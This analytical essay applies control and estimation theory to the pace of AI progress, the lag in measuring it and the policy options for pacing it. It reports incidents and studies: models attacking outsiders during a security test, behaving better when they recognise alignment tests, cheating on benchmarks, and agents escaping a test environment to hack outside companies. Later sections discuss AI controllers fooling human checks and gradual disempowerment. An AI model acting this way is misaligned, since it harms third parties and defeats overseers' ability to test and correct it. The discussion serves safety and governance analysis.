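Two learners can also keep each other's estimates from settling. If the first bank's default rate rises with the second bank's estimate, with a slope of 0.9, and the second bank's default rate falls as the first bank's estimate rises, with a slope of −0.9, the estimates move in cycles that widen by about 3% a round.

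Farina and Perdomo extend their random-mixture result to several learners. If each learner's average regret shrinks to zero, none could have done noticeably better over the whole run by using a single fixed model on the same data. The models may never settle, so the guarantee is of little use to someone who needs to know what the market will do next week.

### When the equation itself goes out of date

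In the cases so far, the parameters changed but the equation kept its form. A system that rebuilds itself, as AI systems do when they help develop their successors, can also gain new parameters, respond to new inputs or follow a different equation.

Suppose an update to the transmission's software makes the valve's pressure depend on engine speed as well:

y = k·u + b + m·v + e

where v is the speed on a scale from 0 to 1 and m is 20. An estimator that still uses the regressor (u, 1) has no place for m. If v happens to be half of u at all times, the estimated slope rises from 70 to 80 and the predictions remain accurate. When the software later changes how it chooses v, the predictions fail. At u = 0.5, for instance, the old equation predicts 25 bar, but if v drops to 0 the pressure is 20. None of the true parameters moved.

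A forgetting factor can hide the mistake. If v wanders slowly, the estimate of b follows it, and the engineer sees an offset that drifts for no apparent reason. Tracking error then depends on how fast v moves, whereas measuring v could allow the controller to predict the change.

Each extra parameter that the estimator allows to drift adds to the prediction error, so adding every possible input to the regressor makes predictions worse. Testing for a new input is less demanding, since by Raginsky's information argument the minimum number of readings grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 100 candidates whose predictions differ by a tenth of the noise, the minimum is about 320 readings, and with a million it is about 1,240. The list of candidates can therefore be long, but the test cannot find an input that is not on it, however many readings there are.

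Limits on what any estimator can do survive a change of form. Someone who is told the new equation still faces noise and drift, and someone who has to discover it cannot do better. Guarantees that a method will succeed usually don't survive, because their proofs assume a known equation:

| Earlier result | After a change of form |
|---|---|
| Error floor σ√q for a random walk | Still a minimum |
| Kailath's count of unknowns against readings | Still applies, with more unknowns |
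| Error formulas and stability proofs for RLS | Lapse until the regressor is right again |
| Xie and Guo's limit for an unknown function | Applies if the new function then stays fixed and depends only on the measured state |
| Integral feedback | Works if the sign, strength and delay of the response stay within range |
| Convergence of retraining | Lapses if people's reaction to a given model changes |

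Not knowing which parameters are active has its own cost, which for Heckel and Bölcskei's radio channels was a halving of the identifiable area.

### Tests that a model recognises

AI models can respond differently when they recognise a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, they gave the model a hacking exercise with a permitted target and recorded whether it attacked outsiders instead.

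Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, compared with 0.3% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But the newer Claude models wrote far more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model keeps to the limits it has been given. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

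Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it suspected a test. For awareness alone to explain its 0.3% attack rate, it would have had to suspect a test in about 99.5% of runs and attack as often as Mythos 5 in the rest. If it suspected a test in only 90% of runs, its attack rate in the others would be 3%, which is still a large improvement. However, its written reasoning may not reveal every suspicion, so the records can't establish whether awareness explains the improvement.

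The finding shows that the measured attack rate depends on what the model takes the situation to be. A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than in real use, while one that believes its surroundings are simulated may behave worse because it sees no harm in attacking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it attacked in 32%. The finding doesn't show that any model set out to deceive its testers, or that the newer models changed in response to AISI's tests.

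An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing the cue and keeping the model the same. For the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some runs without the line, the true effect of suspicion is larger than the 27 percentage points measured.

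## How fast the AI economy changes and how fast it is measured

A model that recognises a test can make a single measurement unreliable. Measurements of AI also go out of date, because companies release new models, cut prices and reorganise work before the measuring is finished. Whether measurement can keep up depends on how fast these things change and how late the results arrive.

### Costs, abilities and release dates

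In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game puzzles. The decline is fastest just after a score is first reached, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later.

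In one example, an AI model that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question to run in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, another model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A reader, Nils Lehr, commented that investors' money lets AI companies run at a loss, so part of the fall in price may be subsidy. Estimates of the fall also differ widely by method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another, and other work that found a range of 10- to 1,000-fold.

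The best-known measure of AI abilities is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time, measured in hours of a human expert's work. METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, mostly on software tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which is 17-fold growth per year.

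Companies also measure how well agents do the work of in-house researchers. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks delegated by researchers without human intervention. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

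Their use of agents grew faster still. The median researcher used about $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October.

According to Anthropic's index of its own research work, Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude produced some of the ratings.

New models also arrive more often. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted flagship releases from seven companies. The average gap between releases across all seven companies was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. A single company released a flagship about every 106 days in 2025 and about every 55 days in early 2026.

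### Adoption, jobs and productivity

AI use spreads more slowly than AI prices fall. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) lists newer data in which near-daily use more than doubled.

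The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks. The share of US firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, a growth rate of about 1.6-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives two more growth rates, both from November 2026, for the computing behind the AI economy. The table lists them with the others.

| Quantity | Change per year |
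|---|---|
| Time horizon of the best models | up 17-fold |
| Cost of a given benchmark score | down 13-fold |
| Worldwide capacity to run AI agents | up 4.6-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | up 4-fold |
| Share of US firms using AI (2023 to 2025) | up 1.6-fold |

Tracking the last row requires much less speed than tracking the first. The last row is also closest to what governments usually try to steer. But the Census question has a yes-or-no answer, so a firm that tried a chatbot once counts the same as one that handed half its work to agents.

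AI also looks less capable, and its progress slower, on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task horizons projected from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied.

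Employment statistics can miss changes that AI makes to work. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while people go on picking and packing. The workers' tasks, pace and hours may all change, but employment figures stay the same because the workers keep their jobs. The first visible sign may be slower pay growth or shorter hours, which have many other causes.

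### How late the readings arrive

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs for the pay period that includes the 12th of each month and usually publishes the count about three weeks later. It revises the figure in each of the next two months and corrects the whole series once a year against employers' tax records. In September 2025, its preliminary correction lowered the count for March 2025 by 911,000 jobs, about half the growth it had reported for the preceding year. By then, the figures for some of those months had been wrong for well over a year.

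Readings can also come late or not at all. A government shutdown in autumn 2025 delayed the September job count by seven weeks, and the Bureau never collected October's data for the household survey, which gives the unemployment rate.

Noise delays the detection of a change in productivity growth far more than publication does. The Bureau publishes a first figure about five weeks after each quarter. Suppose quarterly growth, at an annual rate, scatters around its average by 2.5 percentage points, and AI permanently raises that average by one point. The mean of n quarters has a standard error of 2.5/√n, so the one-point rise equals two standard errors only after 25 quarters, or more than six years.

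Evaluations of AI models are quicker but have to cover more ground. METR runs each model six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory they take a day. In practice the equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and people check whether the model cheated, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. METR's dated log allows a comparison with release dates:

| Model | Released | Time horizon published | Delay |
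|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February | 15 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April | 36 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 8 May | 31 days |

A new flagship came out every eight days, so two to four newer ones typically appeared while METR was working on each of these. METR also skips some models for lack of staff, and in May 2026 its list of recent models without a figure included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The delay can disappear if the work starts before release. For example, METR published its figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day OpenAI released the model.

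Broader assessments take longer. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered the four weeks to 16 March 2026 and, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, appeared on 19 May. That month METR (2026) also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. By then Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Mythos Preview. METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions.

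The test is also starting to reach the limit of what it can measure. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Metavert's page adds that some of the strongest models undermine the test by cheating. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

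Revisions affect these measures as they do the job counts. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied yearly growth from 10-fold to 17-fold.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) kept the same tasks and varied the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. This suggests that analysts know the horizons' growth rate better than their level, at least for a given set of tasks.

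Even if AI time horizons double at a steady rate, the speed of progress may be changing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them half an hour were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

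### From a change to a corrective act

Inside a company, the whole learning loop can run in days. OpenAI described an example in an earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service on which it trained models. It paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

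In the week after those restrictions, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59%. The amount given to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI's measurements thus showed within a week that most of the displaced computing power had moved to other models.

Laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act has applied in general since August 2026. But according to Liu, its duties on high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring start on 2 December 2027, and those on AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The original dates were 16 and 12 months earlier. The duties in listed areas will have taken six years and eight months from proposal to force.

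New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. An Illinois law requires independent audits of large developers starting in 2028.

Liu suggests timing three intervals separately: how long a change takes to become reliably visible, how long institutions then take to begin a substantive response, and how long support takes to reach the people affected. Only an enforceable change, a formal review or money counts as a substantive response, so a public statement does not end the second interval.

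METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main conclusion is that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI assistance probably accounts for most of the speed-up. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

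| Event | Date | Months since the change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rate of improvement begins to rise | October 2025 | 0 |
| METR carries out its assessment | October 2026 | 12 |
| METR publishes it | November 2026 | 13 |
| State law first requires an outside audit | 2028 | 27 at the earliest |

An audit adds another measurement, so a correction that relies on audits would take longer than 27 months. Illinois passed its audit law before METR published, so the law wasn't designed for this change. Auditors will check a company's safety practices, which may reveal little about the pace of its research. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents doesn't help either, because a doubled pace of research is not an incident.

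The delay could be shorter. Anthropic could have reacted to its own data, and a regulator with general powers could open a review without waiting for 2028. The 13 months before publication would shrink if outsiders measured continuously instead of once. But even with continuous measurement, a doubling takes some time to show up in any series.

Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

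### An 18-month delay

Suppose a government acts on AI cost figures that are 18 months old. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, it falls about 47-fold in that time (13 to the power 1.5). A job that cost $1,000 in the figures would cost about $21 when the policy takes effect.

If the fall is steady and the government knows its rate, the delay does no harm, because the government can correct for it by dividing by 47. The harm comes from departures from the trend, which have several sources.

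The rate of price decline is uncertain. At 7-fold a year, the low end of Roodman and Bye's figures for games, the $1,000 job would cost $54. At 19-fold, the high end for mathematics, it would cost $12. AI would undercut a $30 wage bill only at the faster rate, so a policy that depends on that comparison also depends on which rate is right.

Random departures from the trend add up over the delay. Suppose each quarter's fall misses the trend by a typical factor of 1.3, independently of the others. The variance of the log error then grows in proportion to the delay, so after six quarters the forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.9. Halving the delay to nine months reduces this to 1.6.

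Changes in the rate of decline harm forecasts most. If the rate doubles on a logarithmic scale just after the last reading, the cost falls about 2,200-fold in 18 months. A forecast that assumes the old rate is then off by a factor of 47, as large an error as ignoring a steady trend. METR's finding concerns abilities at one company, not prices, but a doubling of pace is evidently realistic. With the quarterly scatter assumed above, a doubled rate of price decline would be detectable after about two quarterly readings, compared with 25 for the one-point rise in productivity.

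The cost of reaching a given score on the science test fell 725-fold in just under 18 months, 15 times the drop that the average trend implies. Costs fall faster for new scores, but if the quarterly decline slows evenly from 66% to 32% over two years, a new score should become about 140 times cheaper in 18 months, which is only about a fifth of the actual drop. The example may be extreme, since Roodman and Bye chose it to make a point.

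The calculation assumes that benchmark cost is a proxy for what the government cares about. Firms adopt AI far more slowly than its price falls, so an 18-month-old adoption figure would be off by only about a factor of two.

### A policy that takes two years to work

Kailath's condition sets a different kind of limit. An estimator can follow a changing system only if the system's memory L times its bandwidth B is at most 1. If a retraining grant affects employment for two years after it is paid, L is two years, so B can be at most 0.5 per year. B counts positive and negative frequencies together, so the fastest cycle an estimator can follow has a frequency of 0.25 per year. The grant's effects can therefore be identified only if they vary on cycles of four years or longer, which is about the time from ChatGPT's release to December 2026.

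Collecting statistics more often does not change this limit. With quarterly data, the grant has eight unknown effects, one for each quarter after payment, and estimating them takes eight readings during which the effects stay the same. With monthly data, there are 24 effects and estimating them takes 24 readings, so the effects must still stay the same for two years.

The illustration makes several assumptions that favour the government. Its data contain no noise, although real employment figures change for many reasons besides the grant. The government can pay the grant in sharp bursts two years apart purely to learn its effects, and can work them out afterwards using data from later years. A government that has to decide now, from noisy data, would need slower change than this.

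The limit also assumes that the effects at different delays vary independently, which makes them harder to track. If they rise and fall together in known proportions, there is one unknown instead of eight. If four regions respond alike and pay the grant six months apart in rotation, together they provide a sample of each effect every six months, which is enough for cycles of one year. The limit applies to arbitrary variation, so an effect that drifts steadily in one direction can still be fitted with a trend.

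Measures that work quickly are easier to learn about. If a rule's effects are over in three months, an observer can follow cycles as short as six months. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, whose main effect on computing use appeared within a week, are closer to this case than a retraining grant is.

### Quantities without a public series

A learning loop for the AI economy would need several quantities that no regular public series covers, including how tasks are divided within jobs. Liu finds no widely adopted public framework that tracks where robots running general AI models are deployed, which tasks they take over, and what happens to wages and hours. Counts of industrial robots measure how many machines a country has, but not whose work they changed. The same gap exists for AI agents in offices.

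Mira, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, argued that the useful series would be the cost per completed task that someone can check, including the cost of retries and of the person who signs off. Mira expects this cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. OpenAI has a similar problem with its indicators. The amount of code its researchers produce is easy to count, but how that amount relates to research progress is uncertain.

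An estimate of the drift variance is missing too. Forecasters publish trends in cost and ability, but a controller also needs to know how far outcomes typically depart from those trends. Estimating this takes years of dated forecasts scored against outcomes.

No one routinely records the delays either. Liu's three intervals could be measured for each sector, along with the share of deployments that reporting covers. That share matters because a government may react quickly to the cases it sees but see only a few.

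Some of the most useful measurements are private. METR could share its main conclusions about Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

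## Whether an AI-run economy outruns every learning loop

Late statistics and slow laws may still be good enough to steer an economy, and better ones may not be. A stronger claim is that once AI systems run the economy and keep rebuilding it, no learning loop can keep up, whoever operates it. That claim needs four premises:

1. Within one loop delay, the economy changes unpredictably by more than any controller can tolerate.
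2. Correcting the economy requires an up-to-date model of how it responds.
3. Nobody can make the loop fast enough.
4. Nobody can slow the economy down.

Together they imply the conclusion. If any one of them is false, people may still be able to stay in control. The writers who come closest to this argument each defend only part of it.

### Who makes the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy without a sudden AI takeover. People now influence the economy partly through voting and consumer choice, and partly because it can't function without human workers. That dependence disappears as AI takes over the work. AI labour may also become too fast and complex for people to oversee, and reviewing it may take more AI. Speed is only part of the worry, because an economy could be under perfect control and still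 serve goals that most people don't share.

Bengio and colleagues make a weaker claim, that AI abilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested. But Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, so they don't assume that the gap will keep widening.

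Liu connects governance lag to two older ideas. The "pacing problem" is that law changes more slowly than technology. The Collingridge dilemma is that people can most easily shape a technology before they know its effects, and once they know them, it is hard to change. In control terms, measurements of the system improve as the controller's influence over it weakens. Liu treats the lag as something governments can shorten.

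Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its own successors, and that this process, left unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". But he rejects the fourth premise, since the essay is a plan for slowing down.

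### How much surprise a controller can tolerate

The threshold applies when deviations compound at a rate the controller can't predict, or when it can't predict the effect of its own input. A fault that spreads from one company's AI agents to another's would be a deviation of the first kind. Shocks that only push the economy off course don't cross the threshold, because a working controller keeps the deviations bounded, though bigger shocks cause bigger ones. Even a steep fall in the price of AI would be a shock of this sort, unless it set off something that compounds unpredictably.

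Suppose a fault's growth typically departs from its average by a factor of 1.3 each quarter, the scatter assumed earlier for AI prices, and the government knows exactly what its own policy does. If the logarithm of the growth is normally distributed, its variance over an 18-month delay is 6 × (ln 1.3)², or 0.41. The variance of the growth is then e^0.41 − 1 = 0.51 times the square of the average growth. The government can control the fault only if this variance stays below 1, which means the fault must grow less than 1.4-fold, on average, in 18 months. With a nine-month delay, the limit rises to 2.1-fold in nine months, or 4.4-fold in 18.

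Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that economies change much more slowly than AI does, because there are limits on how fast people can develop AI methods, build products with them, and adopt those products. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electric power hardly appeared in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that their view holds even if AI learns to improve itself, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI.

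This evidence applies to wages, employment and adoption, which still change far more slowly than AI prices. It has little bearing on harms that occur without adoption. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The hacks didn't require any customer to change a workflow. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on slow diffusion for such cases. A follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, bases its labour-market argument on diffusion and proposes resilience against misuse, meaning defences spread across society.

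Slow diffusion may also end abruptly. Liu notes that once firms have installed general-purpose robots, a software update could give all the robots new abilities. A regulator that had estimated a slow drift from years of installation data would then face a jump.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism of the pessimists, arguing that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress. If unemployment or political conflict disrupted AI development, the economy would slow down without anyone planning it.

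### Correcting without a model

The second premise does not always hold. Integral feedback controls the hydraulic valve without estimating its slope, and a fixed rule can control a system whose parameters stay within a known range. Central banks raise interest rates when inflation is too high, without needing a record of which tasks AI has taken over in which firms.

Coarse figures can also be easier to predict than detailed ones. Suppose an economy has 100 equal sectors, and each sector's output typically differs from its forecast by 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the total is off by about 1 point. If a tenth of the error variance is common to all sectors, the total is off by about 3.3 points. If many sectors run on a few companies' models, their errors may have a good deal in common.

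Late data limit how strongly such a rule can respond. Suppose a government adjusts a policy every month in proportion to the latest gap from its target, using readings that are 18 months old. The rule is stable only if each adjustment removes less than about 8.5% of that gap. At 5%, swings around the target fade. If the economy then becomes twice as responsive to the policy, the same rule removes 10% and the swings grow.

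A change in the direction of the response is worse, because a rule designed for one reaction does harm under the opposite one. A tax on AI use, for example, might lead firms to hire people or to move the work abroad. Reactions can also hide the gap. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that regulated companies learn to satisfy the categories in the rules while harm moves to places where monitoring is weaker. The measured gap then closes, and regulators see no reason to tighten the rule. Paz recommends simulating such reactions before a rule takes effect and revising the rule afterwards, but the simulation again requires a model.

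Coarse rules also control only the variables they target. Output and inflation can be on target while workers' share of income falls, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. A government could add that share to its targets, but each extra target generally needs its own policy instrument.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour safeguards that need even less knowledge. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops it when a reading passes a limit. They also suggest giving AI systems only the access a task requires and making their actions reversible. Regulators introduced new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. A breaker works only if a high reading is still a sign of danger and stopping is safer than continuing. If hospitals and payment systems come to depend on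 AI agents, switching the agents off may do more damage than the fault.

### Which parts of the loop AI can speed up

AI can speed up measurement and correction as well as the economy itself. If it sped them all up equally, the tracking problem would stay the same, because only the unit of time would have changed. The difficulty comes from the parts of measurement and correction that don't speed up.

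Suppose an 18-month loop takes three months to collect and analyse data, nine to agree on a response, and six for the response to take effect. If AI collects and analyses the data ten times as fast, the loop still takes 15.3 months. If the government also decides ten times as fast, the loop takes 7.2 months, but a government could hardly do that without handing much of the decision to AI.

Liu proposes a way to save time that involves less delegation. Governments would require companies to report where they deploy robots and what happens to work there. They would also legislate in advance that certain readings trigger a review or release money from a standing adjustment fund. In the example, this halves the loop to nine months by removing the nine months of deliberation. Under the assumptions of the spreading-fault example, the tolerable growth over 18 months rises from 1.4-fold to 4.4-fold.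 Legislators have to anticipate a problem to write a trigger for it, so the proposal does nothing about a change that nobody thought to measure.

An economy run by AI agents might be easier to observe than one run by people, because agents can log everything they do. But extra readings reduce the tracking error only slowly, and logs from agents that use the same model may contain the same errors. Faster analysis also can't produce readings of events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will learn slowly about people and institutions, since societies won't allow rapid experiments on them. That would also limit how quickly a government's AI could learn what a policy does.

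So the third premise is currently true of ordinary legislation, which takes years, but not of AI companies, which have restricted their own models within days.

### When AI runs the loop

AI systems could do the measuring, modelling and correcting instead of people, and could keep an accurate model of the economy that no person understands. The people in charge would then need to identify the AI controller rather than the economy. Its inputs are economic data, its outputs are decisions, and its unknown parameters describe how it weighs one goal against another.

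The controller changes too. In early 2026, one company released a flagship model about every 55 days. If a government replaced its controller that often, and testers needed 31 days to report on each version, people would have an up-to-date report for only 24 of every 55 days. Testing each version before it takes over avoids the gap, but it means running an older controller for a month.

Rarer faults take more testing to find. Testers need about 1,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 0.3% of runs, and about 300,000 for one that occurs once in 100,000 runs. A new version of the controller may have new faults. These estimates assume that the controller behaves in tests as it does in use.

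People could instead check a sample of real decisions. Suppose the controller makes 10,000 decisions a day and reviewers examine 100 of them at random. They would find a fault that affects one decision in 1,000 after about ten days on average, and that wait depends on the sample size, not on the total number of decisions. A fault that affects one decision in ten million would occur about every three years, and the sample would have a 1% chance of including it. Reviewers must also be able to recognise a bad decision, which gets harder as the economy becomes less like anything they know.

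Narayanan and Kapoor accept that approving every AI decision usually turns the person into a rubber stamp, and they expect people to keep control by other means. Their model is closer to a nuclear reactor, where narrow automatic tools handle the fast parts and people control the whole. They also mention simpler, more reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones. A simple monitor that stays the same for years is much easier to identify than a controller that changes every two months. But a monitor built for earlier controllers can miss new kinds of fault.

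A good controller keeps the economy calm, so people rarely see how it acts in a crisis. The slope of a well-regulated valve stays unknown for the same reason. People could stage drills as probing signals, but the controller might recognise them as drills.

Several AI controllers may also react to one another, like the two banks whose combined feedback was unstable. If governments and companies all hand their loops to AI, they could speed up the drift that each is trying to follow.

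None of this shows that an AI-run loop must fail. People would have to check the AI controller, which is a smaller problem than understanding the whole economy, but the controller can recognise their tests. Even if it tracks the economy well, human control can fail if the controller's goals were wrong or have shifted and nobody notices.

### Slowing the economy down

Governments already slow the use of AI in some sectors. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US regulator's supervision of medical devices as an example. The 2026 proposals instead target the development of the most capable models.

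On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to pace the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the letter asks for the option to slow down, not for a slowdown now. Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing whatever the others do, even though all may prefer a joint slowdown. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework.

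Amodei's September essay tries to weaken the dilemma by proposing that outside evaluators work inside each company, with an employee's access, so that promises can be checked. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. Under one such limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

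Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because AI has great benefits. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China.

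Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and in that time found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly short and supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations might be enough to reach dangerous levels. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

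David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to restrain (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September, he told the companies to slow down on their own and ask for nothing in return. He wants product liability, not an approval regime, to discipline AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also thinks the fears are overblown and told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

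The charge of capture matters because a company that helps write a speed limit can shape it to suit itself, but it doesn't settle whether a limit would work. Liability has an advantage as feedback because courts don't need to forecast how the economy will develop, and companies that expect to pay damages may take care in advance. But lawsuits take years, and compensation can't undo an irreversible harm. Anthropic's 14-day wait partly supports both sides. A company can evidently slow down alone, as Sacks says, but Anthropic chose less than a quarter of the wait its own chief executive recommends.

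The tracking formulas give a rough estimate of the benefit of a wait. The table assumes that a company now produces a generation every 55 days, that the wait adds its full length to each cycle, and that each generation brings the same amount of unpredictable change. The last column assumes that AI makes everything in the cycle except the wait instantaneous.

| Wait | Pace compared with now | Fall in typical error from noisy readings | Fall in typical error from loop delay | Most generations possible per year |
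|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 80% | 6% | 11% | 26 |
| 60 days | 48% | 17% | 31% | 6 |
| 90 days | 38% | 22% | 38% | 4 |

Slowing a system down improves estimates only slightly but does more to offset late action, since halving the error from noisy readings takes a sixteenfold slowdown and halving the error from loop delay takes a fourfold one. It helps most when the system is just past the threshold where control fails, because a modest slowdown can then make control possible. In the spreading-fault example, halving the speed has the same effect as halving the delay.

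The table probably overstates the effect today, because companies develop several models at once and the wait would apply only to models much stronger than their predecessors. The cap on generations matters more if AI shortens the rest of the cycle, though it doesn't limit how large each step is.

A wait also gives testers time to finish. A 60-day wait from release would have covered METR's publication delays of 15 to 36 days, but a 14-day wait would not. The 14 days start when training ends, which helps, but METR's testing alone could take most of them, leaving little time to act on the result.

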